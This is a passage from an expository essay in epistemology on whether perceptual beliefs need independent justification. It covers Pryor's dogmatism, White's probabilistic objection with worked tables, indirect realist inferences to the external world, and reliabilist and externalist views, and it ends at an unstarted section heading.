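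Koons argues that even beliefs about colour aren't basic. He imagines Jones, who calls a thing black whenever it looks black to him and doesn't know that lighting affects how colours look. At night a dark blue coat looks black to Jones, so he says it is black. Koons thinks that Jones is never justified in calling a thing black, even when it is, because he can't distinguish black things from things that merely look black. Koons also describes painting part of a wall at home pale yellow with his wife. They couldn't make out the colour that evening under the indoor lights, but because they understood lighting, they waited for daylight instead of concluding that the paint had faded. They then saw that the paint had too much green in it.

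The story about the paint suits dogmatists quite well, since what Koons knew about his lamps worked as a defeater. It stopped him from trusting how the wall looked, but that doesn't show that it was part of his reason for trusting the wall's look in the morning. The case of Jones is more difficult. He has no defeaters, so a dogmatist has to say that he is justified in believing that the blue coat is black. Perhaps he is, as a four-year-old might be. He shouldn't count as *knowing* that his black shoes are black if he would have said the same of blue ones in the dark, but a belief can be reasonable without being knowledge. Koons also suggests that Jones hasn't really mastered the concept of black. But that concerns what you need in order to have a belief, which Pryor separates from what justifies it.

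Michael Bergmann's objection, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses a less ordinary case. Some animals can sense electric fields, and presumably these experiences justify their beliefs about what is nearby. But if you suddenly had such an experience for the first time, it doesn't seem that you would be justified in believing that there was a medium-sized animal about three feet behind you. A dogmatist can reply that the sensation wouldn't make it *seem* to you that an animal was there, just as a sign in Finnish doesn't make it seem that the shop is closed to someone who can't read Finnish. This is a fair reply, but it means that some experiences justify beliefs only after you have learned to take them in a certain way. It also leaves dogmatists with little to say against someone to whom it does seem, out of the blue, that there is an animal behind them. Experiences shaped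 by a person's own fears or expectations raise a similar difficulty.

### Hands and fake hands

G. E. Moore famously argued that there is an external world by holding up his hands. Here is one hand, he said, and here is another, so external things exist. Pryor's view partly vindicates him. If seeming to see your hand justifies you in believing that you have one, you can infer that you are not a handless brain in a vat having experiences of a hand. You don't need to have ruled out that possibility beforehand.

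White (2006), in *Problems for Dogmatism*, argues that this gets things the wrong way round. His best-known argument, which Moretti, in *In defence of dogmatism*, sets out step by step, is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose that before you look, you divide your confidence among three possibilities:

- **Hand.** You have a hand, and it will look as if you do: 0.50.
- **Deceived.** You have no hand, but it will look as if you do: 0.01.
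- **Neither.** You have no hand, and it won't look as if you do: 0.49.

Your confidence that you are not deceived is 0.50 + 0.49 = 0.99. Then you look, and it appears that you have a hand. That rules out "neither". The other two possibilities keep their ratio of fifty to one and must again add up to 1, so your confidence that you have a hand becomes 0.50 / 0.51, or about 0.98. The only other possibility left is that you are deceived, so your confidence that you are not deceived has fallen from 0.99 to about 0.98.

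This is less strange than it sounds. Nearly half of your confidence that you would escape deception belonged to the possibility that no hand would appear at all, and you have just lost it. A deceiver, on the other hand, would have made a hand appear, which is what happened. Here are some other starting points:

| Hand | Deceived | Neither | "Not deceived" before looking | "Hand" after looking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
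| 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

In every row the last number is smaller than the one before it, and no choice of starting numbers could make it larger. If *h* is your initial confidence that you have a hand and *d* is your initial confidence that you are deceived, your final confidence that you have a hand is *h*/(*h* + *d*). That can never be greater than 1 − *d*, your initial confidence that you weren't deceived.

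White draws two conclusions. The first is that Moore's inference doesn't work as Pryor says it does. Its looking as if you have a hand can't be what justifies you in believing that you aren't deceived, since the experience makes that less likely. The second, which is more serious for dogmatism, is that an experience justifies you in believing that you have a hand only if you have independent justification for thinking that it isn't deceptive. You can end up 98 per cent confident that you have a hand only if you were at least 98 per cent confident beforehand that you weren't going to be deceived, and the experience can't have given you that earlier confidence. White doesn't require you to have thought about deceivers, since you can have justification for believing something that has never crossed your mind.

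The last row of the table is one of White's own examples, as Moretti retells it. While you are asleep, someone draws one of three cards from a hat and follows its instruction, which is to leave your hands alone, replace them with fakes, or cut them off and leave the stumps. You wake up knowing this but not which card they drew, lift an arm and seem to see a hand. You can now rule out the stumps, but the chance that your hands are fake has risen from a third to a half.

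*A Puzzle for Dogmatism* gives an example in which half the tables in a building are red and half are white, and one room in three has red lighting that makes white tables look red. You walk into a room and see what looks like a red table. This rules out only a white table in ordinary light. The probability that the table is red rises from a half to three quarters, but the probability that the lighting is ordinary falls from two thirds to a half. Seeming to see a red table is therefore also a small piece of evidence that the lighting is misleading.

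If White is right, something other than perception has to justify our initial trust in the senses. *The Perils of Dogmatism* (Wright 2007), which also criticises Pryor's view, favours what Wright calls entitlement, a rational warrant that doesn't depend on evidence. On that view, the regress ends with a general assumption that we may rely on how things look, rather than with how the window looks. We neither have nor need evidence for that assumption.

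### Must trust come first?

Some dogmatists accept the arithmetic but deny that it shows anything about what a belief rests on. Nicholas Silins points out that you can need a justification without your belief resting on it. Whenever you are justified in believing that you have a hand, you are also justified in believing that a hand is a hand and that you exist, but nobody thinks these are your grounds for believing that you have a hand.

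Moretti, though he also defends dogmatism, doesn't find this convincing. On White's result, you need at least as much justification for thinking that you aren't deceived as you end up having for the hand, not just some, and the natural explanation is that your confidence in the hand depends on it. That explanation is plausible in the case of the cards, but the arithmetic alone doesn't establish it, because it also applies to headaches. When you seem to be in pain, your confidence that you are in pain can't be greater than your earlier confidence that you wouldn't seem to be unless you were. It would be odd to conclude that your belief that you have a headache rests on that earlier confidence. In fact the result holds for any evidence and any conclusion. Brian Weatherson discusses a closely related argument that nobody can learn from experience that, if a certain piece of evidence is present,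 a certain hypothesis is true. He thinks that to reject one of its premises you have to give up at least one of five principles, all of them reasonably strong.

Other dogmatists say that White has misdescribed what you learn. In his calculation, you learn that it *looks* as if you have a hand. But according to Pryor, the experience justifies you in believing that you *have* a hand. Miller, in *How to Be a Bayesian Dogmatist*, therefore proposes that the experience should directly raise your confidence that you have a hand. Richard Jeffrey's standard rule for this lets you become more confident of something without becoming certain of it. You then divide your remaining confidence among the other possibilities in the same proportions as before.

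Suppose that the experience raises your confidence that you have a hand from 0.50 to 0.95. The remaining 0.05 is split between "deceived" and "neither" in their original ratio of 1 to 49, so your confidence that you are deceived falls from 0.01 to 0.001. If you then notice how things look and rule out "neither", your confidence that you aren't deceived is about 0.999, up from 0.99, as Moore would have wished. White's limit no longer holds either. If you were only 75 per cent confident at the start that you weren't going to be deceived, as in one row of the table, the same steps leave you about 97 per cent confident that you have a hand.

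Probability theory allows this, because it covers how to adjust the rest of your beliefs when an experience changes one of them, but not which one the experience should change. But nothing in the theory requires you to choose 0.95 either, and the method gives the wrong answer for the three cards. If seeming to see a hand raised your confidence to 0.95 there, you would be nearly sure that your hands were real, although fakes would have looked exactly the same. Miller can say that knowing about the cards is a defeater, which takes away most of the experience's force. Presumably the force should come back gradually as fakes become rarer, say with one fake card in ten, then one in a thousand. White has a simple explanation, which is that the experience counts for as much as it does because you are justified in thinking that fakes are rare. The dogmatist has to say instead that suspecting a fake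 takes support away from your belief, and that the absence of suspicion adds nothing.

Moretti's own reply is similar to Miller's. He thinks that having an experience and believing that you are having it are different pieces of evidence. The experience of a hand supports the claim that your hand isn't a fake, whereas the belief that you seem to see one counts against it. White thinks that if noticing how things look should make you less sure that the hand isn't a fake, the experience alone should too. Moretti denies this, but he agrees that noticing lowers your justification for thinking that you aren't deceived. So on his account, a person who never thinks about their experiences has more justification for ruling out deception than someone who does, which is hard to accept.

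Some philosophers would rather change the theory of probability. As Moretti reports, Pryor has proposed that your confidence in a claim and your confidence in its opposite needn't add up to 1. If you have never thought about fake hands, you may have little confidence either way, and the experience can then raise your confidence that your hand isn't a fake. Weatherson lets a rational person have a range of degrees of confidence instead of a single number, and changes the rule for revising them. In *On having no reason*, Kung (2010) imagines an unfamiliar card game. Not knowing the rules, you treat each outcome as equally likely. You then learn the rules and find that the outcomes are equally likely. Your confidence in each outcome is the same, but you now have a reason for it. So an experience might give you your first reason to believe that you aren't deceived, even if your confidence in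 that belief falls from 0.99 to 0.98.

Jehle and Weatherson (2012), in *Dogmatism, Probability and Logical Uncertainty*, go further and question the logic. The arithmetic relies on dividing your confidence that you aren't deceived into two parts, one for the case where a hand appears and one for the case where none does. Ordinary logic guarantees that one of these cases holds. But in intuitionistic logic, which some mathematicians and philosophers prefer, you can't assume that either a claim or its denial is true, so you can't always divide your confidence this way. Jehle and Weatherson construct a model in which a hand's appearing raises the probability that you aren't deceived from as low as you like to 1. They know that few people will change their logic to save a theory of perception. But they prove that someone only slightly unsure which logic is correct can have consistent degrees of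 confidence that behave as dogmatists want, though they don't show that anyone ought to have them.

Kung's reply comes closest to what divides the two sides. In the card case, your confidence that you will escape having fake hands comes from counting the cards, and it should fall when you seem to see a hand. White treats ordinary life as a card game with very good odds. But nobody has counted the brains in vats, and dogmatists can say that 0.99 doesn't represent any reason you had before you opened your eyes. Critics answer that the dogmatists' principle has no reason behind it either. They say that such principles have all "the advantages of theft over honest toil", in Russell's phrase, because they give us the answer we want without any argument that appearances are a guide to the world. Indirect realists think there is such an argument.

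## Can we infer the external world from how things appear?

Indirect realists agree with the sceptic that only appearances are directly present to us in perception, and that we need a good reason to trust them. They think we have one, because the best explanation of how things appear is that an external world makes them appear that way.

A doctor who sees a rash and concludes that a child has measles is making what philosophers call an inference to the best explanation. She can't see the virus, but it would explain the rash better than anything else she can think of. Indirect realists apply this reasoning to the whole external world at once, so they can't take the doctor, the child or the rash for granted.

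### Doing without sense-data

For much of the twentieth century, indirect realists held that appearances are sense-data. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sense-Data*, the modern form of this theory goes back to a 1903 paper by G. E. Moore, and Russell took it up. On this theory, when you seem to see a red apple, you are aware of something red and round, a sense-datum, whether or not there is an apple. The sense-datum has exactly the qualities it appears to have, and it really exists, unlike an imagined unicorn.

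At first the theory left open what sense-data were. The sense-datum you have when you see an apple could have been the apple's front surface. The argument from illusion persuaded Moore and Russell that it was not. If a red apple looks green in strange lighting, the sense-datum is green but the apple's surface is red, so they cannot be the same thing.

But if sense-data aren't parts of apples, it is hard to say where they are. Nothing in your brain turns yellow when you look at a yellow cup. If sense-data aren't physical at all, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out elsewhere, it is unclear how one could be to the left of another or make your arm reach for the cup.

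In his 2007 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on perception, BonJour also argues that sense-data are unnecessary. To be aware of a yellow sense-datum, you presumably have to be in a state of mind that reflects its yellowness. But whatever produced the sense-datum could have produced that state of mind directly. If being aware of the sense-datum made no difference to your state of mind, it is hard to see how you could learn anything from it.

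An indirect realist can argue for the external world without sense-data. The argument also works on the adverbialist account, on which you are simply sensing in a certain way. According to BonJour, this is because an experience supports a belief through what the experience is like, not what it consists of. The argument can therefore start from the fact that it looks to you as if there is a yellow cup.

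### Locke's fire and Russell's cat

John Locke gave an early version of the argument in his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1689). He can call up the memory of a rose's scent whenever he likes. But if he looks at the sun at noon, he can't help having the experience that follows, so he thinks something other than himself must be producing it.

Locke also thinks that the senses confirm each other. Someone who sees a fire and doubts that it is real can put a hand in it. Locke can choose which letters to write on a sheet of paper, but once they are there he can't choose to see different ones. If somebody else then reads the page aloud, Locke hears the words he meant.

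The first point is weak on its own, because dreams and headaches also come without our choosing them. Descartes wondered whether some unknown power in his own mind might be producing his experiences without his willing them. The second point is stronger, but the agreement of several witnesses proves little if they all have the same source. BonJour notes that neither feature favours matter over Berkeley's alternative, that God gives us our experiences directly and in an orderly way.

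In *The Problems of Philosophy*, Russell argues from the gaps between experiences. Suppose you see a cat in one corner of the room, look away, and then see it in another corner. If the cat is only a series of appearances, it stopped existing and then began again in a new place, without crossing the space in between. It is also hungrier than it was this morning, and it would be odd for its appetite to grow while it didn't exist. Nor could your appearances of it be hungry, since the only hunger you feel is your own. Russell says a patch of colour can no more be hungry than a triangle can play football. The cat's movement and hunger are both easy to understand if it is a real animal that exists when you aren't looking.

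Russell grants that there is no contradiction in supposing that the whole of life is a dream, and he doesn't claim to have proved that there is a cat. He thinks the ordinary view is simpler, meaning that a single familiar story about a cat makes sense of appearances that would otherwise be unrelated. He can't mean that it involves fewer things, since a world where the cat exists all day contains more than a world with only a few glimpses of it.

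### What a world in space explains

BonJour looks for features of experience that suggest a world in space, not just some cause or other. One is what he calls sensory routes. As you walk from the kitchen to the front door, you have a series of appearances, of the fridge, the hallway, the coats and the door, each shading into the next. When you walk back, you have them in reverse. If you go through the garden instead, you have a different series that ends at the same door, so the two routes make a loop. The obvious explanation is that you are moving among things that mostly stay where they are, and seeing the ones nearby.

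The other feature is that the order has gaps. You blink, the lights go out, or you fall asleep on a train and wake up forty miles away. You plant a seed, go away and come back to a plant. No rule about appearances alone covers these cases, but rules about a world that carries on while you aren't looking do. BonJour concludes that experience is orderly enough to need an explanation, but its order is too incomplete to explain itself.

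Hasan (2018), in *Skepticism and Spatial Objects*, uses geometry to make the point more exact. In 1436 the artist Leon Battista Alberti described a way to draw a scene as if you were tracing it on a window. A single tracing never determines what is on the other side of the glass. Three lines that meet in a Y might be the corner of a box, or three separate sticks that happen to line up from where you are standing.

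You can tell the corner of a box from three loose sticks that happen to look joined by stepping to one side. The lines of the corner stay joined while the angles between them change a little, but gaps appear between the sticks. Suppose that the sticks would look joined from only one viewpoint in a hundred, and a corner from every viewpoint where you can see it. Then seeing the lines joined from one viewpoint makes a corner a hundred times more probable, relative to the sticks, than it was before you looked. Seeing them joined from a second, unrelated viewpoint makes it ten thousand times more probable than it was at the start.

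The same geometry explains why bushes beside a railway line seem to rush past your train window while a distant barn hardly moves, and why a coin looks elliptical from most angles. Hasan argues that we can infer an external world because one relation, the projection of solid things onto a point of view, accounts for a huge variety of appearances.

Indirect realists following Locke hold that only some features of an appearance have counterparts in the world. BonJour thinks that you are justified in attributing a feature to the world only if you need it to explain your experience. To explain why a tomato looks red, you need facts about how its surface reflects light, but you don't need the tomato to have the colour you experience. On this argument, you have reason to believe that the tomato is round, but not that it is red in the way it looks.

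### Hume's objection

Hume thought that no argument of this kind could work. We learn that fire causes smoke by finding the two together many times. To learn in the same way that windows cause appearances of windows, we would have to observe both the window and its appearance, but we only ever have the appearance. In the last section of the *Enquiry*, Hume says of our perceptions that the mind "cannot possibly reach any experience of their connexion with objects".

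BonJour replies that we can know a cause by how well it explains things, without ever having observed it alongside its effect. For example, early in the twentieth century, physicists accepted that atoms existed largely because atoms explained why tiny grains in water never stop jittering, even though nobody had watched atoms hit the grains.

A follower of Hume could answer that the physicists had seen other things collide, so they were extending a kind of cause they already knew. The indirect realist has no known external causes to extend, and so needs inference to the best explanation to be reasonable before we know anything about the world.

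Some philosophers agreed with Hume but didn't want to be sceptics, so they reinterpreted beliefs about objects as beliefs about experience, a view called phenomenalism. John Stuart Mill described material things as "permanent possibilities of sensation". On this view, to believe that there is a table in the library is to believe that you would have appearances of a table if you had appearances of going to the library. This belief requires no inference to anything beyond experience.

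BonJour raises several objections to this. You understand the claim that there are penguins at the South Pole, but you probably have no idea which series of appearances would guarantee that you had got there. It is also unclear what appearances could make it true that in 1000 BC a pine tree stood where your house is now. Roderick Chisholm pointed out that something could go wrong at the last moment in any series you describe. You might go blind at the library door, for example, and have no appearances of the table even though it was there.

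Phenomenalism's worst problem is accounting for other people's minds. Their thoughts and feelings are not among your appearances, so a consistent phenomenalist would have to say that talk about your sister's headache is a roundabout description of your own experience. Phenomenalists also can't explain why appearances are so orderly, because they have given up everything outside experience, so they have to accept that order as a brute fact. If you want an explanation, you have to risk an inference that, as Hume objected, you can't check against observed causes.

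### The same appearances, two explanations

Vogel (1993), in *Dismissing Skeptical Possibilities*, treats scepticism as a contest between theories that explain the same data, namely your experiences. One theory is that ordinary objects cause these experiences, and another is that a demon does.

Probability theory shows what is at stake. Suppose that your confidence that there is an external world is *w* before you take your experience into account, and that the only alternative is a deceiver, so your confidence in the deceiver is 1 − *w*. Let *a* be the chance that a world would give you orderly appearances like yours, and *b* the chance that a deceiver would. Your confidence in the world should then become

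*wa* / (*wa* + (1 − *w*)*b*).

If *a* and *b* are equal, they cancel out and you are left with *w*, exactly where you started. Here are some examples:

| Confidence in a world beforehand | Chance that a world gives orderly appearances | Chance that a deceiver does | Confidence in a world afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
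| 0.99 | 1 | 1 | 0.99 |

In the second row, you know nothing about the deceiver's aims. It could have given you patternless flashes of colour or one unending note, so the orderliness of your experience is strong evidence against it. The sceptic will say that this deceiver wants to imitate a world, which makes it certain to produce the appearances you have, as in the first row. But if you thought that only one deceiver in a hundred would want to do that, your initial confidence in that kind of deceiver should have been 0.005, not 0.50. Either way, you end up with 0.99 confidence in the external world.

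The third row shows that the realist has the same problem. An external world might have been a cloud of gas, or so chaotic that nobody in it had any orderly experiences. If you have to specify a stable world with eyes and cats in it, your initial confidence in that should be lower too. Whichever way you set things up, the result depends on how probable each specific hypothesis was before you had any experience. Berkeley noticed something close to this when he wrote that if there were no external bodies, we might have the same reasons to believe in them that we have now.

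Whether the inference succeeds still depends partly on what experience is like. Vogel imagines Frank, who has a normal life until he seems to wake up as a strange creature in a laboratory and discover that his life was an experiment. He gets used to this, then seems to wake up somewhere else, and this keeps happening. Vogel isn't sure what Frank should believe, but Frank's experience clearly gives him less reason to trust the latest scene than yours gives you. So the inference could have failed if your experience had been more like Frank's.

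Some philosophers think it is reasonable to start with very little confidence in sceptical hypotheses, and so to reject them, just because of what they are. Vogel objects that this explains nothing, since it amounts to saying that we are justified in rejecting them because we are justified in rejecting them. We reject contradictions at once because they can't be true, but a story about a deceiving demon could be true. And if sceptical hypotheses were as plainly defective as contradictions, it would be strange that they worry anybody.

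Schwitzgebel (2022), in *Credence-First Skepticism*, recommends estimating these probabilities case by case. He gives almost no credence to being a brain in a vat, but he takes dreams and computer simulations more seriously. Someone who thinks there is one chance in a thousand that they are dreaming might, if nobody is around, spread their arms to see if they can fly. To do better than guess, he says, we have to find out how lifelike dreams are and whether future societies could create conscious beings inside computers. This is good advice for someone who already mostly trusts their senses, but an indirect realist who is still trying to justify that trust can't use it.

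### Is the deceiver a worse explanation?

The indirect realist has to show that the world hypothesis was more probable than the deceiver hypothesis from the start. BonJour tentatively suggests that the deceiver hypothesis depends on the world hypothesis, because a deceiver chooses which appearances to give you by working out which ones a world would give you. So the deceiver hypothesis succeeds only if a world could explain your experience and the deceiver could also imitate such a world. The world hypothesis needs only the first condition, so it can fail in fewer ways.

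There are two problems with this. As BonJour recognises, if the deceiver is all-powerful, it can't fail to imitate a world, so the second requirement adds no risk. And although two claims together can't be more probable than one of them alone, that rule doesn't apply here. The realist claims both that a world could explain your experience and that such a world exists, and the deceiver story doesn't include the claim that it exists.

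Vogel (1990), in *Cartesian Skepticism and Inference to the Best Explanation*, takes a different approach, which Hasan describes and criticises. Suppose a computer contains a file for every object in the ordinary world. When the wind would have blown a sheet of paper off your desk, the wind file instead triggers the paper file, which gives you the experience of seeing the paper move. The computer story has the same structure as the ordinary one, so the two may seem to explain equally much.

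Vogel answers that being in space is enough to make objects obey some rules. Two stones can't be in the same place at the same time, and this seems to be part of what it is for stones to take up space. But two files in a computer can contain the same entry for "place". The computer story therefore needs an extra rule that they never do, and needing more rules of this kind makes it a worse explanation.

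Hasan is not sure that the example works, because perhaps only the forces between their particles keep two stones apart. Vogel's better example is that the direct way from your house to the shop can't be longer than the way via the post office. But the demon hypothesis could also explain this without an extra assumption. If the demon pictures a space with your house and the shop in it, instead of using files, it can't picture the direct way as the longer one. Kevin McCain replies on Vogel's behalf that the demon still has to choose to picture such a space and stick to it. Hasan answers that the world also just happens to have one stable arrangement instead of another.

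Hasan himself argues that a computer that links each file to each appearance separately would need countless unrelated links, whereas the world needs only projection. The sceptic can avoid this problem by giving the deceiver a model of the world and a rule for working out how it would look from any point, as a video game does when it draws a room from the player's position.

But Hasan says the demon hypothesis then needs an extra assumption. The demon's model includes the far side of the Moon and the inside of every stone, yet you only get appearances of what is near you and facing you. On the ordinary view, this is because only those things affect your eyes. On the demon hypothesis, the demon has to intend to give you just those appearances, and nothing in the ordinary view corresponds to that intention.

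The demon story does without the physical universe, but Hasan argues that it still has as many parts as the world, plus the demon's intention, because the demon needs an idea for every object and process that does any explaining in the ordinary story. This assumes that an idea of a mountain adds at least as much to a theory as a mountain does, and the sceptic has no obvious reason to accept that. The ordinary story also has a gap, since nobody can say how events in a brain produce the look of red, which Berkeley complained about too.

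Even if the hypothesis that the external world exists is more probable than each of its rivals, that may not be enough to justify believing it, as Hasan acknowledges. Suppose it has a probability of 0.10 and each of ninety rivals has a probability of 0.01. It is then ten times as probable as any one rival, but the probability that it is false is 0.90.

### Why should the simpler story be true?

All of these arguments assume that a simpler or more unified explanation is more likely to be true. The usual evidence for this is that simple theories have done well in science, but we know of this success from experiments that people saw. In *The Reliability of Sense Perception* (1993), William Alston criticised all such arguments because he thought nobody had shown that the physical world explains our experience better than rival explanations do, at least without relying on what perception has taught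 us.

When you argue from appearances to an external world, you can easily rely on perception without noticing. You might do this when describing the evidence, for example by saying that your appearances of the hallway were regular except when the light was off, which refers to a physical light. BonJour is aware of this risk, and uses ordinary situations only to point to patterns that he thinks are in the appearances themselves. You might also do it when judging the explanation, since a demon may seem far-fetched only because you have never met one, which you know from experience.

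The indirect realist therefore needs simplicity to be a sign of truth independently of experience. An argument from probability shows that you can't treat infinitely many explanations equally, but it leaves open which ones to favour. Suppose you had an endless list of possible explanations of your experience. Your confidence in all of them together can't come to more than 1, so at most a hundred can have a probability of 0.01 or more, and at most a thousand can have 0.001 or more. After some point in the list, all the explanations must be very improbable, whether you order them from simplest to most complicated or alphabetically.

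Sometimes a preference for the simpler explanation doesn't need this kind of support. The box was a better explanation than the three loose sticks because the sticks would probably have looked different. The simpler explanation also made different predictions, so experience can decide between the two. But the hypothesis that a demon is picturing a box predicts the same experiences as the hypothesis that there is a box.

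A realist can reply that if simplicity counted for nothing, we couldn't even use past experience to predict future experience. Every time you have seemed to let go of a cup, you have seemed to see it fall. This fits the hypothesis that cups always seem to fall, but it fits equally well the hypothesis that they seem to fall until next Tuesday and then seem to float. A sceptic who expects appearances to go on as before is already favouring the simpler hypothesis. The reply works against sceptics who accept ordinary predictions and doubt only the external world. It doesn't show that they are right to accept those predictions, and someone who relies on simplicity to predict experience might still refuse to rely on it for conclusions about what lies beyond experience.

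### Berkeley on likeness

Berkeley objects on different grounds that it makes no sense to say that appearances resemble external things. An idea, he writes, "can be like nothing but an idea". A colour can only be like another colour, and a shape like another shape. If we can perceive the things our ideas are supposed to resemble, then those things are ideas themselves. If we can't, he asks how a colour could be like something invisible.

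This weakens BonJour's reason for preferring the external world as the explanation. He finds it more direct to explain a rectangular appearance by a rectangular surface than by something with no shape, such as a thought in God's mind. That preference makes sense if the appearance is a sense-datum, which really is rectangular. But if you are only sensing in a certain way, nothing in your mind is rectangular, and the experience resembles a matchbox no more than the demon's thought does.

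The realist can answer that you can learn about a cause from an appearance that doesn't resemble it. A tune doesn't resemble the dots on a page of music, but someone who knows the rule connecting them can work out one from the other. In Hasan's argument, the rule is projection, which determines how a matchbox will look from each place. You can also describe the matchbox by its geometry without referring to how it looks. This answers Berkeley's charge that the realist is talking nonsense, but the realist can no longer use resemblance as evidence for the external world and has to rely on the simplicity of the rule.

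### Nobody reasons like this

People hardly ever infer from appearances that the objects around them exist. A child who sees water running down the window just believes that the window is wet. If the child's belief is justified only by an inference, the child must have that inference available in some way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers think this asks too much of ordinary people. BonJour disagrees, saying that ordinary people can quite easily see that the common-sense view is the better one.

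BonJour's answer has some merit, since a person can have an inference available without having rehearsed it. A four-year-old who has never heard of explanations still looks behind the sofa for a ball that has rolled out of sight. But the argument BonJour defends also has to show that an external world explains how things appear better than a deceiving demon does. He found only a tentative reason to think so, and a four-year-old is unlikely to have a good one.

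Russell calls our belief in the external world instinctive. He says we find it already in ourselves as soon as we begin to reflect, and he doesn't think we get it from an argument. On his view, the argument about the cat comes afterwards and gives us some reason to keep the belief and no reason to drop it. An argument can do this even if not everyone has thought of it. But we still need to know what makes the child's belief reasonable before any such reflection.

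Reynolds, in *Effective Sceptical Hypotheses*, uses this point against the sceptic. He notices that the familiar sceptical stories all explain our experiences, and he thinks this makes them persuasive by misleading us into treating our perceptual beliefs as conclusions about what best explains those experiences. If our perceptual beliefs have another kind of justification, a rival explanation doesn't threaten them. Dogmatists would agree, but they must then answer White's argument that you need some prior assurance that you aren't being deceived.

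### Does intentionalism do any better?

Intentionalism can be confused with indirect realism because both have been called "representationalism". An indirect realist thinks you are directly aware of the appearance, while an intentionalist thinks the experience is only the means by which you are aware of the world.

Vogel (2019), in *Is Cartesian Skepticism Too Cartesian?*, argues that this change doesn't defeat the sceptic, though many philosophers have hoped it would. Suppose that Rex and Homer are identical in every molecule and you see Homer. You can't tell by looking that he isn't Rex, because Rex would have affected your eyes in the same way. The sceptic can say that a well-programmed computer could also affect them that way, without mentioning inner objects or even experiences. To answer, you need to explain why a difference your senses can't detect matters in one case and not in the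 other. A theory of what experience is doesn't provide that explanation.

So an intentionalist can accept the inference to the external world, or can think that experience justifies beliefs without one. In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, which 1,785 philosophers completed, intentionalism was the most popular theory of perceptual experience. It appears in PhilPapers' *Survey Results* under the name "representationalism", beside sense-datum theory as a rival:

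| What respondents accept or lean towards | Share |
|---|---|
| **Perceptual experience** (1,323 answers) | |
| Representationalism (intentionalism) | 39% |
| Disjunctivism | 16% |
| Qualia theory | 15% |
| Sense-datum theory | 5% |
| **The external world** (1,764 answers) | |
| Non-sceptical realism | 80% |
| Idealism | 7% |
| Scepticism | 5% |

Qualia theory is the view that experiences have felt qualities that don't consist in representing anything. The other respondents gave various answers, and some people chose more than one. Few philosophers now believe in sense-data, but we can't tell from the survey how many of the 80 per cent would base their realism on an inference. An adverbialist, a qualia theorist or an intentionalist might do so.

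### What the inference rests on

If the inference works, your belief that the window is wet rests on how the window looks and on the judgement that a wet window best explains that look. The look is an experience, not a belief. If BonJour is right that being aware of an experience can justify a belief about it, the chain of reasons ends in something outside your beliefs, and so in an external ground.

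If we infer the external world from how things appear, our grounds are the appearances. When you see a line of paw prints in the snow and conclude that a fox has gone by, your evidence is the prints, and you would have had the same evidence if somebody had pressed them into the snow with a stick. In the same way, Alice and Bob have the same grounds for believing that there is a cup of coffee in front of them, though only Alice's come from a cup. This suits the indirect realist, since it explains why Bob is just as reasonable as Alice. It will disappoint anyone who wanted perception to put the cup itself among Alice's reasons, because on this account she only infers that the cup is there.

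## Must we be able to tell that our senses are reliable?

If Alice only infers that there is a cup of coffee in front of her, the cup isn't among her reasons. It could still help make her belief a good one if beliefs like hers depend on cups in the right way. Externalists think this kind of dependence can justify a belief, or turn it into knowledge, even if the believer knows nothing about it. On their view, what a belief rests on can be external not only because it isn't a belief, but also because the believer couldn't discover it by reflection.

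### Armstrong's thermometer and Goldman's processes

The Australian philosopher David Armstrong introduced this use of "externalist" in print as part of a reply to the regress. In *Belief, Truth and Knowledge* (1973), he proposed that when you know something without inferring it, a natural relation holds between your belief and the fact that makes it true. The simplest candidate is causation. On that account, you know that the room is hot because its heat caused you to believe it.

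Armstrong thought causation wasn't enough for knowledge. He imagined someone so deranged that almost any strong stimulus makes him believe there is a certain sound nearby. One day that sound itself causes the belief. The belief is true, but it isn't knowledge, because a bright flash would have convinced him just as well. So Armstrong required a lawlike connection which guarantees that if the person has the belief, it is true. He compared the believer to a good thermometer, whose reading the laws of nature tie to the temperature.

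Armstrong was writing about knowledge, and Goldman (1979), in *What Is Justified Belief?*, applied a similar idea to justification. According to his theory, reliabilism, a belief is justified if the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs. Beddor (2026), in *Reliabilism and its Rivals*, recounts Goldman's main evidence, which is that the processes we think badly of, such as guesswork and wishful thinking, often lead to error, whereas seeing, remembering and careful reasoning usually don't. A reliable process can still make mistakes, so a justified belief can be false.

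Reliabilism stops the regress by treating inference differently from seeing. An inference starts from other beliefs, so it only has to give true conclusions when those beliefs are true. Seeing doesn't start from beliefs, so it has to be reliable by itself. If it is, your belief that the window is wet is justified without a further belief about your eyesight, and you can use it to support your belief about the rain.

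This also gives reliabilists an answer to the sceptic, who says that our perceptual beliefs would be unjustified even if the world were just as we think it is. Reliabilists reply that if the world is as we think it is, our senses are reliable, and so the beliefs are justified. You might object that you can't tell whether your senses are reliable. A reliabilist will ask how you came to believe that they are. If you relied on your memory of how often they have been right, and that is a reliable way to form such a belief, you are justified in believing that your senses are reliable.

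The theory is hard to apply, though, because any belief comes from many processes at once. In an example Beddor adapts from Earl Conee and Richard Feldman, Smith looks out on a sunny Tuesday afternoon and sees a maple tree. She is using vision, vision in good light, vision on a Tuesday and vision while wearing clean shoes. Each could have a different success rate, and reliabilists disagree about which one counts.

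### Burge's entitlement

Tyler Burge reaches a similar view by asking what perceptual states are. He reserves "justification" for support from reasons the believer can access. He calls support that does not require such reasons "entitlement", and thinks small children and animals can have it without understanding it. Wright used the same word for our right to rely on general assumptions without evidence, but Burge's entitlement applies to particular beliefs, such as the belief that the window is wet, and depends on how well perception works.

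Burge thinks a visual state can represent a surface as sloping only because creatures with that kind of visual system have a history of dealing with sloping surfaces. The state is therefore usually accurate in the surroundings that gave it its meaning. This resembles Davidson's idea that a belief is about whatever regularly causes it, but Burge applies it to perception itself and doesn't need an interpreter. If he is right, the reliability of your eyes in normal surroundings is not an accident. Your belief can rest on what you see, as long as your visual system is working properly and you have no reason to distrust it.

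### Norman the clairvoyant

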